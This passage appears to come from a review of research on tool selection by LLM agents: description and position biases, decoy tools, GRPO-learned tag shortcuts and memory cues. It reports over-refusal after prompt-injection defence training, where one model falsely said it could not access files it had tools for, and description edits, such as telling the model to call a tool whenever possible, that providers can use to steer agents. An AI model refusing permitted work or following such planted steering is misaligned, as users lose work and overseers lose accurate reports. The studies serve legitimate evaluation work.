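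A linear regression on all seven features explained little of the variation. Its R², the share of the variation explained, ranged from 0.143 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.387 for ToolLLaMA. Seven random features fitted to 50 tools would be expected to give an R² of about 7/49, or 0.143, so the regression is no evidence that these features influence GPT-4.1 mini. ToolLLaMA's R² is well above that level, but its regression gave similarity to the tool's general description a negative weight, the opposite of the usual pattern.

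Blankenstein and colleagues got clearer evidence by replacing parts of the tool definitions with random text and measuring how far the distribution of calls moved, again as a total variation distance. Scrambling names, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions together moved the distribution most. For Gemini, scrambling both tool and parameter descriptions moved it by 0.450, and scrambling only the description of the tool it chose most often moved it by 0.419. Scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect, and changing names had weaker and less consistent effects than changing descriptions.

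The effect of an edit varied unpredictably between clusters. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one cluster but hardly changed it in another. Replacing all the descriptions with random text moved the models' choices further from an even split, so the models must have relied on other features, such as the remaining names.

### A preference created by further pretraining

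A model can also come to prefer a tool that its training data mentions often. Blankenstein and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of generated articles, guides and notes that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. That tool's share of calls in its cluster rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end.

The experiment compared the model with itself before the extra training, not with a model trained on neutral text, so some of the change could come from further training in general. But exposure is probably the main cause, because the twentyfold rise was for the tool that appeared in the documents. The tool's share was still below the 20% it would get in an even split, so the experiment does not show that exposure alone can make a tool dominant.

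Model families' preferences also differ enough that *AgentProv* (2026) uses them to help identify which model an online service is running. The paper attributes the differences to pretraining and to later training in tool use, where rewards may strengthen particular cues.

### Edited descriptions and list position

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that editing a tool's description could increase its use more than tenfold. An earlier version of the paper, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), gives the results for individual edits. The researchers took BFCL cases with one request and one suitable tool, then added a copy of the tool with the same parameters but an edited description. They ran each case with the two tools in both orders. For each edit, the table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct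 uses of the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, with advice to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

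The advice to call the tool whenever possible is an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions in their prompts. Following instructions cannot explain the whole effect, because claiming that the tool is the most effective function still gave ratios of 4.4 and 3.2 without that advice. Providers who want more calls can exploit such preferences.

Order matters most when nothing else in the definitions distinguishes the tools. With two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found the same preference for early positions in tasks with up to 160 options. The preference remained when the options were numbered in reverse, so the models were not just choosing low numbers.

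Not every model favours the first position. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave models two neutral descriptions of the same tool. The OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 chose the first in 80% or more of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 21%. A test that uses a single order can therefore make a position effect look like a preference between tools.

### Why parameters matter in some comparisons

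Parameters had little influence in *BiasBusters*, whereas replacing one parameter roughly halved the number of wrong calls in SABEval. In *BiasBusters*, all five tools could handle every request, so being able to fill in the parameters gave the models little reason to prefer one of them. SABEval tested whether models call a tool at all, and there the fit between request and parameters varies from case to case and can change the decision. The scrambles in *BiasBusters* also changed only the parameters' descriptions and kept their names, so the models could often still work out what information a tool needed.

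Parameters can strongly affect which tool a model chooses when equivalent tools take the same information in different ways. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets applications connect to tools from many developers. Li, Qiao and Gao found 78 different sets of parameters among 169 records of tools named send_email. They also tested five models on tools that differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters.

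Of these four, the parameters had the largest clear effect in 19 of 30 combinations of model and type of request. When one of two email tools had its recipient parameter renamed from "to" to "recipient_id", its share of calls fell to between 1% and 10%. Renaming the parameter "receiver" instead left the share between 35% and 51%. The word "receiver" did not appear in the requests either, so the models weren't just matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" made the tool seem to need an identification number instead of an email address. Giving both parameters the same description removed the difference.

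The form of the request also affected which tool the models chose. A tool for proposing changes to a software project can take the project's owner and name as two parameters or as one combined path. All five models preferred separate parameters when the request gave the owner and name separately. When the request gave a combined path, this preference weakened in four models and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus.

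Parameters therefore influence the choice when they make one tool seem a better fit for the request than another. In *BiasBusters*, this difference in fit between the candidates was less clear. Li and colleagues chose which edits to test, so their results do not show that parameters generally matter more than descriptions. Faghih and colleagues' edits show that descriptions can also have large effects.

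### When a preference becomes an error

If two tools can both send an email, neither choice is wrong, so no core feature identifies a correct tool. Although no single call shows a mistake, a consistent preference can still do harm over many requests, for example by sending most paid calls to one provider or repeatedly choosing a slower service.

The same preference becomes an error when only one of the tools can do what the user asks. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra parameter for people who should receive a copy. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when Li and colleagues named that tool's recipient parameter "recipient_id", three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time. Otherwise, the other tool's more familiar parameter name led them to choose it, even though it could not complete the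 request.

Praise in a tool's description can also lead a model to choose the wrong tool. Wang paired a tool whose limit was too low for the task with an adequate one, then added phrases such as "world-class" to the inadequate tool's description. In one case, the user had a 300 MB file and the praised tool accepted files of up to 5 MB. With the praise added, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 51% of the time, up from 16%, and GPT-5.4-mini chose it 21% of the time, up from 0%.

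Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Numerical limits may be different because checking them requires a comparison, sometimes between different units. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices in these numerical cases from 49% to 88%. Both models are small, and Wang separated the numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data.

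### Six kinds of canary tool

Because a wrong choice alone does not show what misled the model, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) added decoy tools, each with a particular flaw, in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. They gave eight models 120 tasks in a simulated environment with 12 ordinary tools. For each decoy, the table shows the share of tasks containing it in which a model called it at least once. The first results column averages the six larger models, which the researchers used through online services.

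| Decoy | Its flaw | Six larger models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | exaggerated claims, such as "research-grade" accuracy | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | needs a login that the description does not mention | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | works only for one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Semantic decoy | returns old stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
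| Temporal decoy | has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | requires something the agent lacks, such as an access key | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The larger models almost never chose a tool with a parameter they could not fill, which fits the finding that models use parameters to judge whether a tool is usable. They were much more likely to choose a tool presented as powerful. For example, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units" instead of the ordinary converter when asked to convert five miles to kilometres.

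Whether that call was an error is debatable. An exaggerated description doesn't show that the tool would fail, and an advanced converter should be able to convert miles. Claude Opus 4.8's call to a tool made only for Mumbai is debatable too, because the user wanted a forecast for Mumbai. The results for outdated data and missing access keys are better evidence of errors, because those flaws can stop the tool from meeting the request.

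For each model, Anand and Chattaraj also measured the average share of a task's calls that went to decoys. The recovery rate is the share of trapped tasks in which the agent later called a correct tool.

| Model | Calls to decoys | Recovery rate | Trapped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 82% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% | 68% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 36% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 63% | 41 |
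| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 55% | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 37% | 144 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 34% | 155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 18% | 162 |

The least capable model called decoys most often, but the ranking did not consistently follow general capability. GPT-4.1 called more decoys than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The two Gemini models differ too little to rank, and the recovery rates of the top four models are based on few cases.

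Trapped agents that recovered completed 52% of their tasks, compared with 16% for those that did not. Some of that gap is probably because stronger models both recover more often and complete more tasks. Even so, an agent can limit the damage of a poor first choice by checking the tool's result and trying another tool, if the first call did nothing irreversible.

Anand and Chattaraj also replaced obvious wording in some decoys with subtler phrases, to check whether strong models avoided decoys only by recognising suspicious words. The average share of decoy calls in the three most advanced models hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1's rate for the capability mirage fell from 57.9% to 49.2% when the wording was less boastful, so the boast explains only part of why the model chose that decoy.

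### Filtering to usable tools and picking at random

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a remedy in which a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the tools that can handle the request. A program then picks one of them at random, and the main model calls it. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

In a separate test of 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, 99.6% of the tools the filter accepted were suitable, and it accepted 88.6% of all the suitable ones. Every request had between two and five suitable tools, so the test did not show whether the filter would reject all the candidates when none was suitable. If it accepted a Nintendo Switch tool for a PlayStation question, picking at random from the accepted tools would not correct the mistake.

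Picking at random makes sense only when the differences between the tools do not matter. If one service is cheaper or more accurate, it would be better to choose on that basis. Shuffling the list is a simpler remedy for position bias. It spreads calls more evenly over many requests but does not remove preferences for particular names and descriptions.

### Showing only the tool for the next step

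*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a stricter filter for tasks with several steps. Each tool has preconditions (the information it needs) and effects (the information or changes it produces). The filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from what the agent already has to the user's goal, and shows the model only the first tool in that sequence.

For example, suppose a user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The agent has the date, a description of the appointment and the new time, but the update tool also needs the appointment's identifier. The filter therefore shows only the search tool, which can supply it. After the search, the filter shows only the update tool. Tools for creating or deleting appointments are related to the request but never appear.

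Babu and Iyer compared six ways of choosing which tools to show, using 102 tasks, 100 tools and four language models:

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong choices per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Five with the most words in common | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Ten with the most words in common | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All whose required information is available | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
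| All on the shortest path to the goal | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next one on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Filtering the list of tools by matching words gave worse results than showing every tool, because it can leave out a necessary tool and keep unsuitable ones that sound relevant. Showing only the tools whose required information was available also gave worse results. That filter is close to the rule "call if the parameters fit", and it keeps tools that can run even if they don't bring the user closer to the goal.

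The 99% success rate is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the filter usually left them only one tool to choose. The filter relied on accurate preconditions, effects and goals supplied by the benchmark. In practice, someone would have to write and maintain this information, and the system would have to turn each request into a precise goal. The benefit also depends on the model. The filter raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate from 48% with all tools visible to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible. For Sonnet 4, the main gain was a much shorter prompt.

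The filter could prevent attribute-matching errors if the effects were specific enough. For example, if the goal were to learn whether a game is on sale in the PlayStation Store, and the only tool's effect were to report Nintendo Switch sales, the filter would find no path and show no tool. But if the goal and the effect were both recorded as "sale status", the filter would select the Switch tool as the next step, and the model would be in the same position as in SABEval.

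## How agents learn to link prompt cues with tools

Extra pretraining on text that mentions a tool can make a language model call that tool more often. Reinforcement learning can create a narrower habit, in which the model calls a certain tool when certain text appears in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

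### Why a reward for the final answer leaves needless calls unpunished

A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times. In the simplest version, a right final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt i then receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

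Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and solves it six times. In three of the correct attempts, it ran a web search and ignored the result. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives correct attempts an advantage of 0.58 and wrong ones −1.73. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the useless search is reinforced as much as the reasoning that solved the problem. *TACO* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the attempt ends well, whether or not the call contributed. *PORTool* (2025) describes the same issue for attempts with several calls.

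Pang and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that useful steps still gain more credit than useless ones over many attempts. If one of the two wrong attempts in the example also included a search, the total credit for searching would be 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, or zero. Training would then neither encourage the search nor remove it.

This cancellation requires some attempts without the tool for comparison, and Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When Not to Act* that existing methods produce very few. If training doesn't penalize tool calls, even a tiny benefit justifies one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that training on final answers alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls on mathematical problems with a Python interpreter available.

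### The tag experiment

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether such training can link a tool to an irrelevant cue. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a web search tool and a Python interpreter and trained it with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions from Natural Questions, which search helps to answer, and half were math problems from DeepMath, for which Python is more useful. In each training run, they added one tag to all 500 questions of one kind and left the other 500 unchanged.

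Three of the tags suggest searching: a source label reading WEB_INDEX_742, the word REFERENCE in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, which is common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggest programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word CODE in brackets. None of the six indicates whether a question requires the tool.

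To define the effect, Yang and colleagues split an input into the content that matters for the task, x_c, and the tag, a. The policy π(T | x) is the probability that the model chooses tool T for input x, and R = 1 means that the final answer is right. A policy has a spurious correlation between the tag and a tool T_s if

π(T_s | x_c, a) ≫ π(T_s | x_c)

and

P(R = 1 | x_c, T_s) ≤ P(R = 1 | x_c, T ≠ T_s).

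In words, the tag makes the model much more likely to choose the tool, and the tool is no more likely than the alternatives to lead to a right answer. A policy that meets both conditions is a shortcut in the usual sense. The definition sets no minimum for "much more likely". It also doesn't require the final answer to be wrong, because a model can make a useless search and still solve the problem.

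The researchers asked each test question once with the tag and once without it, forming a counterfactual pair, and measured the tag's effect as the difference between the two tool-call rates. The table shows how often models searched the web on math problems after training with a search tag on the factual questions. GSM8K is a collection of school-level word problems that did not appear in training.

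| Tag | DeepMath, with and without tag | GSM8K, with and without tag | Trained without tags: DeepMath | Trained without tags: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX_742 | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 2.1% / 2.4% | 1.5% / 0.1% |
| REFERENCE | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.5% / 0.1% |
| "Answer" instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 3.9% / 2.4% | 1.9% / 0.1% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points, for the WEB_INDEX_742 tag on GSM8K. The wording of the tags can't explain this by itself, since the same tags had little effect on models trained without them.

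The habit was hard to detect from final answers. With the WEB_INDEX_742 label, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. The "answer" instruction added searches on only 9.5% of problems but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%, so at least part of that loss must have another cause, perhaps the required format.

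Code tags on the mathematical training questions had almost no such effect. Adding them to factual test questions changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 to +5.2 points. Models never trained with the tags showed changes of up to 5.3 points in the same comparison.

### Does a shortcut require a tool the model uses well?

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between search and Python to how well the model learned to use each tool. During training, accuracy on factual questions in a validation set rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45% and 50%. They conclude that a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model has learned to use the tool reliably, so a more capable agent may be more prone to these shortcuts.

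The search tags might instead have worked better because of their wording. To check this, the researchers swapped the tags, putting code tags on factual questions and search tags on mathematical ones. The table gives the range of effects for all four combinations of tag and question type. Effects are measured as needless calls to the tool that suits the tagged training questions.

| | Tag on factual questions (search) | Tag on mathematical questions (Python) |
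|---|---|---|
| Search tag | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Code tag | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The left column shows that a tag's meaning matters. The model learned to search on factual questions in both cases, but only tags that suggest searching had a large effect.

The swap provides weaker evidence about competence. Search tags on mathematical questions had little effect, but this could be because the model made little progress on the task or because the tag did not match the tool. The evidence for competence therefore depends on comparing search tags on factual questions with code tags on mathematical ones, and these conditions also differ in subject, tool and wording. A stronger test would put code tags on easier mathematical problems, where the model can learn to use Python well.

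Even if that test produced a shortcut, skill with the tool might not be the exact cause. The model answered about 25% of the Natural Questions test correctly before training and about 55% after training without tags. Much of that gain must have come from attempts that used search, and GRPO reinforced searching in prompts that contained the tag. On DeepMath, accuracy was 58.2% before training and 56.4% after, so training put little pressure on the model to change how it used Python. The size of the improvement during training could therefore matter more than the level of skill. Training a model that already used Python well would separate the two explanations, because it should learn to rely on the code tag only if skill is what matters.

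The training was also short, at 30 steps of 64 questions each, or just under two passes through the data. No link between code tags and Python formed in that time, but one might form if longer training made the model better at mathematics.

Yang and colleagues ran each condition with a single random seed, and the results vary between runs. Models trained without a tag scored from 34.8% to 53.2% on untagged questions from 2Wiki, a second factual test. An effect of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise, and so could the ranking of the three search tags. The main finding is more reliable, because all three search tags raised the search rate on both mathematical tests by at least 7.7 points.

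All the runs started from the same base model, and that model may be unusual. Qwen2.5 models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are wrong, which *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces to memorised answers. Other model families might respond to the tags differently.

### How strong the correlation has to be

In the main experiment, the "answer" instruction never appeared on mathematical questions. Yang and colleagues also trained models on data in which some of the questions with this instruction were mathematical. The table shows how much the instruction raised these models' search rate on mathematical test problems.

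| Share of tagged training questions that go with search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 points | +9.0 points |
| 80% | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | +1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | +2.1 points | +0.7 points |

The effect appears in all three runs at 80% or above and in none of the three at 70% or below. Some threshold between those values is plausible, but its exact location depends on one run on each side. The result also covers only one tag and one short training schedule.

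Lowering the share of tagged questions that need a search makes the tag a less reliable cue and adds exceptions to the training data. When a tagged question is mathematical, the agent may search needlessly instead of calculating and get a wrong answer, which GRPO penalises. At 100%, training includes no tagged mathematical questions, so it can't directly correct the habit of searching whenever the tag appears.

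### A reward for necessary calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues judged each tool call separately. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the question, the type of tool and the tool's input. It decides whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. Each attempt then earns

r_total = r_task − 0.5 × (number of calls that the judge considers unnecessary),

where r_task is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with two unnecessary calls earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with none.

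With this reward, models searched on at most 0.3% of math problems, with or without a tag. Accuracy on tagged problems was 91.8% to 92.8% on GSM8K and 55.2% to 58.6% on DeepMath, similar to or higher than accuracy after training without tags.

The tag never appeared on mathematical training questions, so the judge could not penalise the calls that the test counts, and the reward must have worked indirectly. It may have taught the model to consider whether a search is needed, or it may have made the model search less in general. The published results do not show which, because for models trained with this reward they cover only mathematical tests, on which a model that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well.

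The penalty is large enough to make this possible. When the judge labels a search unnecessary, the search raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose a search increases Qwen2.5-7B's chance of answering a factual question correctly by 30 points, but the judge labels it unnecessary because a competent model would know the answer. The search then changes the expected reward by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the model learns not to make it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used a much smaller penalty of 0.05 for every call in a correct attempt. This cut the 7B model's average on three mathematical tests from 5.1 to 1.7 rounds of calls and lowered accuracy by about one point.

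Whether a tool is necessary also depends on the model that uses it. Cheng and colleagues tested four models on arithmetic and found a mismatch between when they needed a calculator and when they called it in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but did not call it in 39.0% of all cases, while Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calls. A judge with one standard for a "competent model" would treat the two models alike.

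Even strong models misjudge when a search would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 could describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs. The model scored 0.85 both without a search tool and when it could decide whether to search. Perfect decisions would have raised its score to 0.94. The study tested models' decisions about their own needs, and judging another model's needs may be even harder.

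Researchers can check a judge's labels against human labels. In *Toolcompass* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol sorted tool calls into direct use, useful trials and unproductive trials, and its labels matched human-reviewed labels on 86% of 200 calls. That judge also received the earlier conversation and the tool's response. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which rewards necessary calls in vision-language models, reports high agreement between its judge and blinded human reviewers. Yang and colleagues report no such check for GPT-5 Nano.

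Chen and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by comparing the model with itself. For each question, at least 2 of 16 attempts must do without tools. A correct attempt's reward is multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min)),

where d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the number of calls in the attempt, c_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 1 and an attempt with one call, when another attempt succeeded with none. If 12 of the 16 attempts were correct, the factor is 0.53. If only 2 were correct, it is 0.92, so the model can still explore tools on hard questions. If no attempt without tools succeeded, c_min is at least 1 and a single call costs nothing.

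Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6 on four sets of factual questions with this method, compared with 46.8 with GRPO, and made 2.08 tool calls per question instead of 2.87. Some of the improvement may come from another part of the method, which weights confident and unconfident tokens differently. Chen and colleagues did not test misleading tags.

### Cues in an agent's memory

An agent can also come to rely on a cue without any change to its parameters. Many agents store records of earlier tasks, called trajectories, and retrieve the records of tasks that resemble the current one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies what happens when these records contain spurious correlations. In a simulated household, for instance, an agent that has to heat something retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and the right action is often to go to the microwave. The agent may then go there whenever a retrieved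 memory mentions a microwave, even if the current task does not call for it.

The type of task is a common cause of the memory and the right action, and here the records include it. In other cases, the records omit the common cause. For example, a well-designed agent might explore in a spiral and also succeed often. If the records omit the agent's quality, spirals would appear to cause success. Selective storage can also create a correlation. If a memory keeps only unusual or successful episodes, every ordinary episode in it is a success, so ordinary behaviour looks better than it is.

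The researchers added such patterns to memory records and measured how often agents relied on them. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks with four memory systems:

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
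| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved ordinary performance but exposed the agent to the misleading patterns. The comparison with no memory exaggerates the risk, because the researchers put the patterns only into memory records, which an agent without memory never reads. The experiment shows that agents follow such patterns when they are present, but it does not measure how often the patterns arise in normal use.

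A misleading record can be deleted, unlike a learned association stored in a model's parameters. But the agent's actions become new records, so a mistaken choice can add to the evidence for repeating it.

The proposed remedy, CAMEL, represents each memory record as a list of numbers and subtracts the average of the records written at the same step. This removes much of what the records share only because of the situation. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL ranks a record lower if its apparent relevance depends on features that mainly distinguish one situation from another. With Llama 4 Maverick and G-Memory, CAMEL raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. Reliance on patterns with a recorded common cause fell from 41.9% to 22.9%. For patterns with an unrecorded one, it fell from 57.6% to 38.3%.

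### Cues that stop useful calls

A learned cue can also stop an agent from making a call it should make. Developers sometimes fine-tune models to resist prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document contains instructions meant to take over the agent. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models with this training on 97 harmless tasks that required tools. Before the training, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B produced a valid first action in about 97% to 98% of tasks. After training with the defence methods StruQ or SecAlign, they did so in 23% to 54%.

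Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcut learning, but models trained with the two methods failed in different ways. Those trained with StruQ mostly produced malformed output, perhaps only because they could no longer write a call in the required format. Those trained with SecAlign refused in 46% to 47% of tasks. One model declined to look for a quarterly report, saying it could not access files, although it had tools to do so. These failures occurred before the agent had read any outside text, so no suspicious phrase in a document could have caused them.

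Evidence for specific cues comes from 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". The original models refused none of them, while the fine-tuned ones refused 25% to 71%. The version of Llama trained with SecAlign refused 1 of 30 texts on general subjects but 14 of 31 on security, so its refusals seem to have depended on both the word and the subject. Pairs of texts that differed only in the suspicious word would show more directly whether the word caused the refusals.

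Defensive training does not always have this effect. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its own defensive training, produced a valid first action in 94.8% of the same tasks and refused only 0.2% of harmless requests.

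## How far shortcut learning explains wrong tool calls

The experiment with tagged questions showed that training can tie a tool to an irrelevant cue. It did not show that ordinary training ties tool calls to parameter fit. For attribute-matching errors to be a case of shortcut learning, four things have to be true:

1. In the training data, parameter fit predicted when a call was right.
2. Parameter fit influences the model's decision, so changing the fit changes how often the model calls the tool.
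3. Errors appear where parameter fit and relevance come apart.
4. The model could have learned to judge relevance from its training data, but relevance has too little weight in its decisions.

If only conditions 2 and 3 held, the model would be biased towards tools whose parameters fit, but the bias might not come from a correlation in its training data. If condition 4 did not hold, the model would simply be bad at judging relevance.

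### What the training data contain

Almost every correct call in a training set includes values for the tool's required parameters, because nobody could write the call without them. It is unclear how many of the refusals involve tools like the Nintendo Switch checker, whose parameters also fit the request.

Liu and colleagues did not count such cases in real training data, and neither did the other studies of wrong tool calls described so far. They also leave open whether the bias comes from general pretraining or from later training in tool use. Pretraining could supply the correlation, since published code is full of function calls with their arguments filled in but rarely shows the functions a programmer considered and rejected. Later training evidently matters too, since ToolACE and Watt-Tool both started from Llama but have very different error rates. Liu and colleagues left out the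 original Llama because it did not reliably follow the format for tool calls, so we can't tell whether ToolACE's training created the bias or Watt-Tool's training reduced a bias already present in Llama.

### How the model uses fit and relevance

The evidence that parameter fit influences the decision is much stronger. Replacing one parameter without changing the request reduced wrong calls by 45% to 83%, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues describe the bias as a shortcut that leads to "bypassing the verification of semantic relevance". Their analysis of attention supports a weaker claim, because the weights that check relevance were still active in wrong calls, though less strongly than in correct refusals.

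Errors also concentrate where a tool's fit and its relevance differ, since the models called far more sibling tools than random ones. But closeness of topic may account for part of that difference.

A shortcut should also cause the opposite mistake of passing over a relevant tool because its parameters seem not to fit. SABEval has no such cases, but Li, Qiao and Gao found a similar mistake. Three models often passed over the only suitable email tool because of an unfamiliar parameter name.

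The attention weights that Liu and colleagues identified with one set of tool templates also reduced wrong calls on held-out templates, so the models' relevance check is not specific to particular tools. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate on the base dataset from 30.4% to 1.4%. Such a small change seems more likely to strengthen an existing ability to judge relevance than to create a new one, although the model may only have learned to compare category names.

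A direct check would be to ask a model separately whether each tool it had wrongly called could do the job. If the model usually answered correctly, it would be giving relevance too little weight when choosing tools. If it usually answered wrongly, poor judgement of relevance would be the better explanation.

### The mere presence of a tool

A tool can change a model's behaviour even if the model never calls it. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment with unnecessary tools, the six models together answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

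The researchers then extended the prompt to tell the model that tools are optional and do not limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly if a tool is unsuitable.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool present | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
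| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on the questions they may answer. The instruction's success supports this. The loss also tended to be large when the tool's function was close to what the question asked for, as when a tool for definite integrals came with a question about an indefinite integral. The numbers are somewhat rough because each model answered each question once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the tested models, judged the answers.

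The shortcut account does not predict these lost answers, because it covers only whether the model makes a call. It also does not predict the effect of an earlier exchange. With the same question and tool, Llama's rate of needless calls fell from 76.0% to 53.0% and Grok's from 16.0% to 2.8% when the conversation already contained a successful use of the tool.

But the presence of a tool can't explain the main results on SABEval, because every case includes a tool and the models declined nearly all the random tools. Having a tool may make models more likely overall to call it or to refuse to answer, but something about the particular tool must account for the difference between random and sibling tools. The instruction might also reduce attribute-matching errors. Paturi and colleagues do not report how often the models made needless calls after receiving it.

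### Misjudged knowledge and need

A model may also call a tool because it underestimates what it can do alone. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* had models answer each math problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of right answers to estimate how well each model knew the material. Given a Python interpreter, Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 rounds of calls on problems where that share was above 90%, yet it often made no call where the share was below 20%.

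The paper describes the ideal decision with an inequality. Calling a tool is worthwhile if

P(right with tool) − P(right without tool) > (λ/R) × extra cost of the call,

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.05, and a model would be right 95% of the time alone and 97% with the tool. The gain is 0.02, so it should not call. If the model puts its chance of being right alone at only 60%, the apparent gain is 0.37 and it calls.

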